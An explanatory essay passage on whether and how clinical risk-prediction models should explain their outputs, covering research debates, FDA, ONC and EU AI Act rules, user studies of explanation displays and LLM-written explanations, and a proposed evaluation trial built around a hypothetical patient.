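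There is less evidence that risk information harms people emotionally. The Finnish trial found no sign that genetic results made people fatalistic or overconfident, though a few people could have reacted badly without noticeably changing the averages. In *The psychosocial impact of receiving a polygenic risk score*, 18 participants in a prostate cancer screening study described little short-term effect on their mental health. People who volunteer to learn their genetic risk may be less easily upset than others.

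Whether patients feel **blamed** has received less attention, and none of the studies above measured it. Mrs. Hadley may take "three admissions in the past year" as a criticism, although she could not have avoided them. A dashboard that leaves out fixed factors and lists only weight, waist size and exercise may be more practical, but a patient whose risk comes mostly from age and family history could wrongly conclude that it is all their own fault. It would be fairer to show the fixed factors separately and say plainly that the patient can't change them.

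**"What if" sliders** can be mistaken for promises of better health. One health worker who tried the diabetes dashboard liked that patients could lower their blood sugar on the screen because "they can see how it improves their health". But the slider shows only how the prediction changes. Doctors use blood sugar to diagnose diabetes, so a model would be expected to predict a lower risk when blood sugar is lower. The slider also doesn't show patients how to lower their blood sugar.

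In Ngai and colleagues' calculator, entering a lower weight sometimes raised the predicted risk, and changing the smoking status could have no effect. The software changed weight but kept cholesterol the same, so the combination may have been unlike that of anyone in the training data. These predictions made several participants trust the calculator less, and one planned to look up whether weight really had that effect. A person who believed the predictions might have decided that losing weight or giving up smoking was pointless.

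## Does a health prediction have to be explained at all?

If explanations seldom improve decisions and sometimes mislead people, a hospital might reasonably leave them out. Some researchers would accept this if the model had passed proper tests. Others would replace a black-box model with a transparent one, or argue that hospitals owe an explanation to the people who use a prediction and the patients it affects.

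### Is it enough to test the model?

The philosopher Alex John London argued for testing in a 2019 article, *Artificial intelligence and black-box medical decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilizes mood, but they used both drugs because they worked. London argues that patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor can explain why. If a simpler model is less accurate, some patients will get worse care. He writes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for this harm.

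In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) dispute London's conclusion but accept that the comparison with drugs is a powerful argument against banning black boxes. They also describe a related argument that doctors rely on colleagues whose minds they cannot inspect, and that people are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards.

Explanations can also falsely reassure clinicians. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current methods cannot justify a clinician's trust in an individual prediction, and they recommend thorough testing instead. A heat map may show that the model relied on one part of a lung, but not whether it detected disease there or a flaw in the image. The clinician has to guess which, and may give the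 model too much credit. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (also 2021), Babic and three colleagues warn that an explanation produced after the fact may not reflect how the model reached its prediction.

Much of the case for testing depends on facts that researchers can check, such as whether a model that does well in one hospital will do well in another. Grote (2023) argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that results for models transfer less reliably than results for drugs, because hospitals label data differently, treat different patients and use different cameras. He cites a study of models that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy, though many relied on the edges of the image, text printed on it or the position of the patient's shoulders.

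Another question is whether accurate predictions lead to better care. Trials of painkillers measure patients' pain. The equivalent for a risk model is a trial that compares patients' outcomes with and without it, and a high AUC on old records is much weaker evidence. The pneumonia network described earlier had the best AUC in its project, but using it to decide whom to send home could have killed patients with asthma. Hatherley and colleagues point to a lack of evidence that even the most accurate medical AI systems had improved patients' health. By London's standard, therefore, doctors do not yet have grounds to trust many of these models as they trust aspirin.

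The strongest evidence against relying on tests alone would be a model that improved patients' outcomes in good trials at several hospitals, then harmed patients elsewhere because of a fault that an explanation would have revealed.

### Should hospitals use only transparent models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also distrusts explanations added afterwards, but she concludes that hospitals should avoid black boxes where they can. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argues that, contrary to common belief, transparent models can usually be as accurate as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful features, as medical records often do. Developers who understand a model can also find errors in its data and improve the next version. Rudin would allow a black box for high-stakes decisions only if its developers had shown that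 no transparent model was as accurate.

Researchers can test whether a transparent model is as accurate as a black box by training both on the same records. In the pneumonia project, the neural networks clearly beat logistic regression. This gap counts against Rudin's view only if no better transparent model could close it, and Rudin's supporters can always say that nobody has looked hard enough. In a later article, Rudin and Radin suggest that a transparent model may always be possible and "we just have not been trying". In practice, then, Rudin and London disagree about who has to look for a better transparent model. Rudin puts the burden on whoever wants to use the black box, while London puts it on whoever wants to give up accuracy.

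Grote defends a more moderate version. He doubts that very simple models will always be feasible, especially for images, and prefers neural networks with some parts that people can follow. His example is a mammogram network that incorporates how radiologists reason from earlier cases. He concedes that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in a new hospital. Transparency makes faults such as the shoulder positions easier to find, but only if someone looks for them.

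### Do people need reasons before they act?

Hatherley and colleagues apply London's phrase to the opposite preference. They argue that favoring accurate black boxes could itself be a lethal prejudice, because a prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. This aversion is more common among experts, among people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque.

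Suppose 100 patients would benefit from a phone call. A black box flags 80 of them and a transparent model flags 75. If care managers act on half of the black box's alerts and 60% of the transparent model's, they will reach 40 patients with the black box and 45 with the transparent model. The less accurate model does better as long as care managers act on more than about 53% of its alerts. (This assumes that both models raise the same number of false alarms.)

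The experiments described earlier give little support for the idea that transparency has such an effect. Doctors in Vienna trusted the system more when it came with a chart, but they followed its advice no more closely. However, most of these experiments tested explanations added to black boxes, and the participants had agreed to use the tool, so the experiments can't show whether clinicians would refuse to adopt a black box or would make better use of a transparent model.

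Other arguments for explanation apply even if it does not improve outcomes. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann and colleagues, 2020) examines the issue from technical, legal, medical and patient perspectives, and concludes that leaving out explanations threatens core values of medical ethics. Patients may need to know the reasons for a prediction to give informed consent or contest a decision, and doctors may need to know them to take responsibility for following the prediction.

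Experiments can test whether an explanation gives patients reasons they can use, though not whether patients have a right to reasons. In Rago and colleagues' study of cancer-risk explanations, members of the public did no better than chance at picking the correct meaning of the percentages. An explanation that a patient misunderstands does little to support informed consent. Grote doubts that patients should have to interpret such output. He would have clinicians explain what the model does, or have consent forms include that information.

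Hatherley and colleagues also distinguish an explanation from a justification. An explanation describes how someone or something reached a conclusion, while a justification gives reasons to think the conclusion is good. "The model gave weight to your three admissions" explains Mrs. Hadley's 30%, but it doesn't tell her why the hospital should rely on the model.

### Different people need different answers

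These disagreements are partly about different tasks. Suppose the hospital offers home nursing only to patients with a predicted risk of 35% or more, so Mrs. Hadley does not qualify.

| Task | Who does it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Check the model | The hospital's safety committee | Tests on local patients and a view of the patterns the model has learned |
| Decide on her care | Her doctor or care manager | The entries behind her 30%, including any that are missing or wrong |
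| Justify the refusal to her | Someone who can answer for the decision | The reason for the 35% cutoff, evidence that the model is reliable, and a way to correct her record |

London's argument mainly concerns the committee's choice of model. Rudin's transparent models would also help the committee, and they would let the doctor see exactly how the 30% was calculated. But Mrs. Hadley can't learn why the cutoff is 35% from either a well-tested model or a transparent one. The hospital may have chosen that cutoff because it has too few nurses, and only the people who made the choice can defend it.

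The positions are also closer than they sound. If trials showed that a black box helped patients more than any transparent model, London would use it, Rudin's rule would probably allow it, and Hatherley and colleagues say they do not want to ban such systems. The choice is harder without such trials, which hospitals usually lack. A transparent model of similar accuracy is then safer, because staff can at least look for mistakes like the one about asthma.

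### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, software that supports medical decisions may count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A 2016 law exempts software for health professionals that meets four criteria. One is that professionals must be able to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), legally nonbinding guidance issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets this criterion.

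To meet the test, the FDA recommends that developers describe the following in plain language:

- the intended users and patients
- the information the software needs about each patient
- how the developers built and tested the algorithm, and on what data
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values

One of the agency's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers disclose that they trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but they don't disclose how those cases were distributed or exactly which information the program takes from the patient's record. Professionals also cannot see which key variables influenced a recommendation. The program therefore fails the test and counts as a device.

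A developer can still sell a program that fails the test, subject to the rules for devices. In effect, the law lets developers either open the basis of their program's advice to review or accept more oversight. The second option is closer to London's position, but device clearance does not always require a clinical trial, so the oversight may fall short of the evidence he has in mind.

The FDA treats software that advises on urgent decisions as a medical device, no matter how well the advice is explained. This includes sepsis alarms and alerts based on hourly oxygen and heart rate readings. The FDA reasons that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, and that people under time pressure are more likely to over-rely on automated suggestions.

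The status of Mrs. Hadley's score is less clear. The FDA treats as a device any software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure from data such as daily heart rate and blood pressure. But it does not intend to enforce the device rules for a tool that estimates the risk of death at 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. A 30-day readmission score could resemble either. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

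The exemption also depends on who reads the recommendation. The FDA's definition of a health professional includes registered nurses and clinical social workers, so many care managers qualify, but patients do not. Software that gives patients recommendations counts as a device no matter how well it explains them, although the FDA does not enforce the device rules for some of these products.

### A federal label that is about to disappear

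A separate American rule covers the software hospitals use for patient records. Since January 2025, federally certified record software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 items of information about the tool, according to the blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs and what its known risks are. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says users must be able to read this information in plain language, on the screen or through a link.

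This label, often called a model card, describes the tool. Mrs. Hadley's doctor could learn from it whether the developers had tested the model on people her age, but not why her risk is 30%.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program, finalized a rule called HTI-5 on October 26, 2026. The rule removes the model-card requirement (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). According to its text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the rule takes effect on December 27, 60 days after its scheduled publication on October 28, and the rest on January 1, 2027. The old requirement is therefore still in force in early December 2026, but only for a few more weeks.

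ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. That criticism is fair if the label was meant to change decisions at the bedside. But a label may be more useful to the committee that chooses and checks a model, and studies of bedside decisions would miss that benefit. Developers who want the FDA's exemption still have a reason to publish much of the same information, but those whose products are already devices or fall outside the FDA's rules may not.

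### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate provisions for organizations that use high-risk AI systems and for people affected by them. Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover matters such as accuracy and known risks, and describe any features of the system that help explain its output. The article does not require a particular kind of explanation, such as SHAP charts.

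Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. The right applies when a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization that made the decision must then, if asked, give them a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

However, this right covers only systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. In health care, these include deciding who is eligible for public health services, pricing health insurance and triaging emergency patients. Many clinical prediction models are instead high-risk because they are medical devices that need outside certification. Article 13 applies to those models, but Article 86 applies only if they also have a listed use. If Mrs. Hadley lived in Europe and a public authority used her score to refuse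 her home nursing, she could probably demand an explanation. If a ward alert failed to flag her, Article 86 would give her no such right, though other laws might.

The 2024 text of the EU AI Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the requirements on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and August 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because they are medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may no longer apply.

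### Can an explanation satisfy the law and still be useless?

None of these rules requires an explanation to be actionable. The FDA asks whether a professional can judge the recommendation. A screen that listed only Mrs. Hadley's age and past admissions, with good documentation of the model and its data, could help her doctor judge the prediction without suggesting anything to do. Under Article 86, an authority could truthfully tell her that her score was below the cutoff, but that wouldn't help her get a nurse.

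An alert can also be useful without meeting the FDA's test, as the Stanford alert was with its checklist of steps for staff. Because its purpose was urgent, by the FDA's reasoning it would not have qualified for the exemption even if it had listed every feature behind each score.

Some of the recommended information could still prompt a useful step, even when it isn't about what causes readmissions. For example, if the screen showed a warning that the model had no records from outside clinics, Mrs. Hadley's care manager might phone to ask whether she already had an appointment.

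Requiring every explanation to name something the patient could change might do more harm than good. Developers could comply by listing modifiable factors whose effects nobody has tested, and an official requirement would make those lists look like medical advice.

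## How are explanations being redesigned for action?

Some designers have tried to make explanations actionable, though no law requires this, by asking health workers what they would do with an explanation. The workers often ask for recommended steps, but the resulting displays seldom include them.

### What intensive care staff wanted

In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) worked with staff at a children's hospital in Pittsburgh. Their model used 146 features to estimate an intensive care patient's risk of dying in hospital. They first wrote down who would read the explanation, where, when and why. They then drafted five displays of SHAP attributions and showed them to 21 nurses and doctors in three focus groups.

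The doctors wanted help deciding which patients to see first and liked displays they could explore. The nurses preferred a short, fixed display with alerts to important changes and information that would help them intervene or justify calling a doctor. The groups were not well mixed by profession, so part of this difference may come from the makeup of the groups.

The final display responds to several of their comments:

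| What staff said | What the display does |
|---|---|
| Separate bars for every feature take too long to read | Combines features from one measurement, such as blood pressure, and shows the details when the user points at the bar |
| A 40% risk is more worrying if the usual risk is 2% | Puts the baseline risk next to the patient's risk |
| "Cr change from min > 0.35" is hard to read | Says that creatinine has risen since its lowest value, and lists the actual values |
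| An odd value may be an error | Charts each measurement over time and highlights the readings the model used |

Staff also wanted to see how the predicted risk itself had changed, because a recent rise may matter more than a risk that has been high for days. Barda and colleagues left this out because they were designing for one prediction at a time. They also left out the patient's treatments, assuming the hospital's record software would show them nearby. That could be a serious gap on a busy ward, because a low score on a coma scale raises the predicted risk but means much less if the child is sedated and paralyzed.

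### Why the model can't supply the recommendation

Several participants wanted the display to emphasize ways to reduce the risk. In Barda and colleagues' experience, clinicians are less likely to use a prediction tool if they have no way to respond to a high risk.

Such advice is hard to derive from a statistical model. The features that predict death may only be signs of illness, and the patterns the model finds often don't match clinical knowledge. The predicted outcome may also be too broad. Children in intensive care die of many causes, and a doctor can't tell which one to treat from a prediction of death from any cause. Barda and colleagues suggest that predicting something more specific, such as death from a cardiac event, would make it easier to recommend a response.

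Some participants bridged the gap themselves by recognizing a set of risk factors as the failure of several organs, a problem doctors know how to respond to. This suggests that the work could sensibly be divided so that the display groups the findings, a clinician names the problem, and guidelines for that problem provide the recommendation. Mrs. Hadley's display could likewise link "no follow-up visit booked" to the hospital's discharge protocol. The model would then only draw attention to the protocol, and the advice would depend on the evidence for it.

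### Revealing the detail in stages

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2023), in *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, tested a rule-based explanation and redesigned it after user feedback. The underlying model predicts a patient's next diagnoses from earlier ones. To explain a prediction, the software generates artificial patients similar to the real one, fits a small decision tree to the model's predictions for them, and turns the patient's branch of the tree into sentences.

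Forty-one health workers, mostly nurses, estimated patients' chances of a heart attack before and after seeing the model's prediction. The median weight of advice, which measures how far they moved their estimates toward the prediction, was 0.12 with the prediction alone and 0.33 with the explanation. This difference was significant, whereas the Vienna experiment found no significant difference. However, every prediction was correct, so the participants might have followed a wrong one just as readily. The explanation did not significantly raise their stated trust or their intention to use the system.

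Many complained that the screen showed too much information and that the diagnosis codes were confusing. One wanted it to "Suggest steps A, B, and C."

The new version opens with a list of patients and their risks. A doctor can click through to a patient's basic details, then a one-sentence explanation without codes, then a timeline of the relevant diagnoses, and then the full history. Ten members of the research team judged it clearer than the old one, but they were not its intended users. The redesign reduces clutter but adds no suggested steps.

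### When the useful step is to correct the data

In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) gave health workers a diabetes model with global explanations, which describe the model as a whole instead of one patient's prediction. In interviews, 16 of 30 health workers found explanations such as a ranking of important features insufficient and not actionable. They already knew that glucose matters in diabetes. One said, "we would need the steps to reduce risk of diabetes".

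The participants could, however, change the model's training data by dropping a feature, excluding extreme values or accepting automatic corrections, and then retrain the model. The dataset had obvious faults, including an unusual number of zeros. One participant concluded that the zeros probably reflected a problem in the system rather than in the patients.

In a separate experiment, 70 health workers had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy above 80%. One group saw explanations of the model, another saw information about the quality and spread of the training data, and a third saw both. In the group that saw both, 16 of 18 people succeeded, and their models were significantly more accurate than those of the other groups. The paper gives success rates of 59% for the data group and 40% for the model group, but these percentages fit the stated group sizes only if they are swapped, so it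 is unclear which of the two had more successes.

The experiment had no group that worked without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations helped. Participants could also exclude whole groups of patients, such as everyone over 80, so a model with a higher accuracy score may not work better for the patients a hospital treats.

Still, health workers can correct data without knowing what causes the disease. Correcting an entry is one of the actions in the catalogue drawn from interviews with doctors and teachers. If care managers keep finding that patients like Mrs. Hadley do have visits booked at one outside clinic, they could report the error with a button, and the hospital could then fix the feature for everyone.

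### Explanations written by language models

Several of Panigutti and colleagues' participants asked for more text, and language models can now write it. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to explain predictions of psychosis risk based on interviews with people aged 12 to 30. One language model summarizes the answers about each symptom. A classifier uses these summaries to predict whether the person is at high risk, and SHAP measures how much each word influenced the prediction. The software then selects the sentence that most raised the predicted risk, and a second language model turns it and the neighboring sentences into a short narrative with a quotation from the interview.

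Twenty-eight clinical experts rated how interpretable they found each format, from 1 to 5:

| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Chart of influential words | 2.18 |
| Text with influential words highlighted | 2.50 |
| Chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| Narrative | 4.08 |
| Most influential sentence, copied from the summary | 4.25 |
| Chart of symptoms with a narrative | 4.32 |

Much of the improvement came from organizing the explanation by symptom instead of by word. The narrative may not have been necessary, since a single copied sentence scored almost as well as the best format. Fong and colleagues collected ratings and comments but did not test whether any format changed a decision.

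*CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to make predictions as well as explain them. The system uses phone-sensor data and weekly questionnaires to predict whether a person will have high levels of depression, anxiety, stress or sleep problems in two weeks. It first describes how the past week differs from the person's usual pattern and labels each piece of evidence. Four agents, all running on the same language model, then assess one problem each and can request more evidence from the record. Another agent combines their assessments, and the four review the result for up to three rounds.

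Some questions have no answer in the record, such as why a person has stopped going out. The system gives these to the clinician to ask the patient. This is a promising kind of recommended action because a question can be useful even if the model hasn't found a cause.

In data from 74 students, CHORAL's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates for high and low states) was 0.673, against 0.672 for a rule that assumed nothing would change. By definition, that rule could not detect any of the 295 deteriorations. CHORAL detected 118 of them, but only 29% of its alerts were correct.

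Twenty-two psychiatry clinicians compared CHORAL with a version that used a single agent. They rated both from 1 to 7.

| Did the system help the clinician... | Single agent | CHORAL | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| see alternative interpretations? | 4.25 | 5.41 | Yes |
| find grounds to challenge the assessment? | 4.45 | 5.07 | Yes |
| identify what needs further checking? | 4.57 | 4.84 | No |
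| decide which concerns to put first? | 4.95 | 5.02 | No |

CHORAL therefore made the assessment easier to dispute but not clearly easier to act on. One clinician called the suggested questions "fairly generic". Others said their priorities depended on the patient's main complaint, medicines and recent life events, information the system did not have. Koh and colleagues also warn that the agents share a model, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

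### How the text can depart from the model

Even fixed sentence templates can distort a rule. In Panigutti and colleagues' system, a diagnosis scores 0.5 if it appeared at the latest visit and 0.25 if it appeared at the one before, and the scores add up. One rule required a score above 0.3125. The software translated this as "diagnosed at least once in the last two visits". A patient diagnosed only at the earlier visit would fit that description but would score 0.25 and fail the rule.

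Language models can depart much further from the source material. In CHiRPE, the classifier uses language-model summaries instead of the interview itself. If a summary contains an invented symptom, even a faithful explanation of the prediction will repeat it.

*Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) tested 14 explanations written by a language model by comparing them with the prediction model's SHAP attributions. Of these explanations, 93% matched the prediction's direction, toward high or low risk. But half cited none of the leading features identified by SHAP, and average alignment was only 0.17 out of 1. The researchers had already excluded another explanation because it revealed the patient's outcome. SHAP is an imperfect standard, since attribution methods can disagree, but the results suggest that an explanation can sound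 right and still give reasons the prediction model didn't use.

Giving the attributions to the language model should help. In *NEURON* (2026), texts generated from SHAP values and retrieved documents covered 94% of the total SHAP weight over 30 runs. This kind of score falls when a text omits a factor, but not when it adds an unsupported claim. A text that mentioned only Mrs. Hadley's past admissions would cover 11 of the 18 points, or 61%. One that mentioned the admissions and the missing visit would cover 100%, even if it also claimed that she lives alone or that a visit would keep her out of hospital.

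To catch such additions, someone has to check each claim separately. *Reverse Probing* (2026) cites evidence that standard scores for clinical summaries agree poorly with experts' judgments, and that claim-by-claim checks do better. CHORAL's test checked only whether each citation matched a real item in the patient's record, as almost all did, and not whether the item supported the claim.

Testers can also change the record and rerun the system. If they add a booked visit for Mrs. Hadley, a missing visit should no longer appear in the text. If they change something the model doesn't use, the stated reasons should stay the same.

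When the language model makes the prediction itself, there may be no separate attributions to compare. People can ask it to justify its answer, but the justification may not describe how it reached that answer. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that an explanation is faithful to the extent that it explicitly controls the prediction. One design that works this way first selects passages from the record and then predicts from those alone. A doctor would know which text the prediction used, but not why that text led to a high risk.

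A faithful written explanation may still not change a clinician's judgment. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), a senior endocrinologist judged a few patients' risk from their notes, then read a language model's explanations and changed none of the judgments. The paper takes this as a sign that the explanations were not unduly persuasive, but it is equally consistent with the explanations being unhelpful. Some of them sounded plausible but overemphasized weak or irrelevant signs.

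### What user studies measure and what they omit

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies in which people used explanations from a working AI model. Thirty-three measured understanding and about 30 measured trust. The studies usually measured understanding by asking people to rate their own, and only two tested it with a questionnaire.

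Twenty-three studies measured how well people performed a task with the system. Twelve of these used images, and only five used tables of patient data, the usual basis for a risk score. Only two studies looked at reliance, which the review defines as willingness to hand control to the machine, and three looked at how people with a particular health condition used explanations.

Many of the studies were also too small for the statistics they reported. Of the 41 that were purely quantitative, 21 had 16 participants or fewer. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues advise researchers who can recruit only a few people to interview them thoroughly instead.

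The review's detailed list of properties to measure includes curiosity, mental effort and confidence, but not whether anyone then acted for a patient or whether the patient benefited.

### A test for Mrs. Hadley's display

A hospital could test those missing outcomes in two stages, starting with invented cases. Before the test, a panel of doctors and care managers would read the case files without the explanations and agree on the right response to each. The cases might include these:

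| Patient | Display | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs. Hadley | 30% risk; three admissions, no visit booked | Find out why, and arrange a visit |
| A patient with a visit booked at an outside clinic | 30% risk; three admissions, no visit booked | Confirm the visit and correct the record |
| A patient with three admissions to another hospital | 10% risk; no admissions | Notice the missing admissions and call her |
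| A patient who sees a specialist nurse every week | 40% risk; advanced heart failure | Leave her care to the nurse and call someone else |

The second and third displays are wrong because the model's data are wrong. The panel needs errors like these because it can't judge a 30% prediction by one patient's outcome. Each case file should also contain a clue to the error, such as a letter from the other hospital.

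The hospital would then randomly assign care managers to see the prediction alone, the prediction with its explanation, or the prediction with the same short checklist for every patient. The checklist might cover whether the patient has an appointment, a way to get there and the right medicines. If the explanation helps only by reminding care managers to look, the checklist should work just as well. All three groups would need access to the same patient records, because otherwise the explanation group might do better just from having more information.

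The main result would be the share of correct responses, reported separately for accurate and misleading displays. A single average could hide the harm from an explanation that helps with good predictions but makes bad ones more persuasive.

The second stage would involve real patients. The hospital should again randomize care managers instead of patients, so that care managers who have learned from the explanations don't also work with patients in the comparison group. For each high-risk patient who leaves without a follow-up visit booked, the hospital would record whether the care manager asked about the missing visit, whether the patient had an appointment within seven days and attended it, and how much staff time this took. It would also count unplanned readmissions to any hospital within 30 days.

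Suppose care managers arrange a visit for 50% of these patients when they see only the prediction and 65% when they also see the explanation. If the hospital could randomize individual patients, about 170 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Randomizing care managers instead might double that number, because some arrange more visits than others regardless of what they see. Testing the checklist would require another group. The trial would still need far fewer patients than one measuring the effect on readmissions.

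The smaller trial could show that an explanation increases the number of visits arranged, but the hospital would need separate evidence that visits prevent readmissions. If the checklist led to as many visits as the explanation, the hospital could use the checklist and leave out the list of features.
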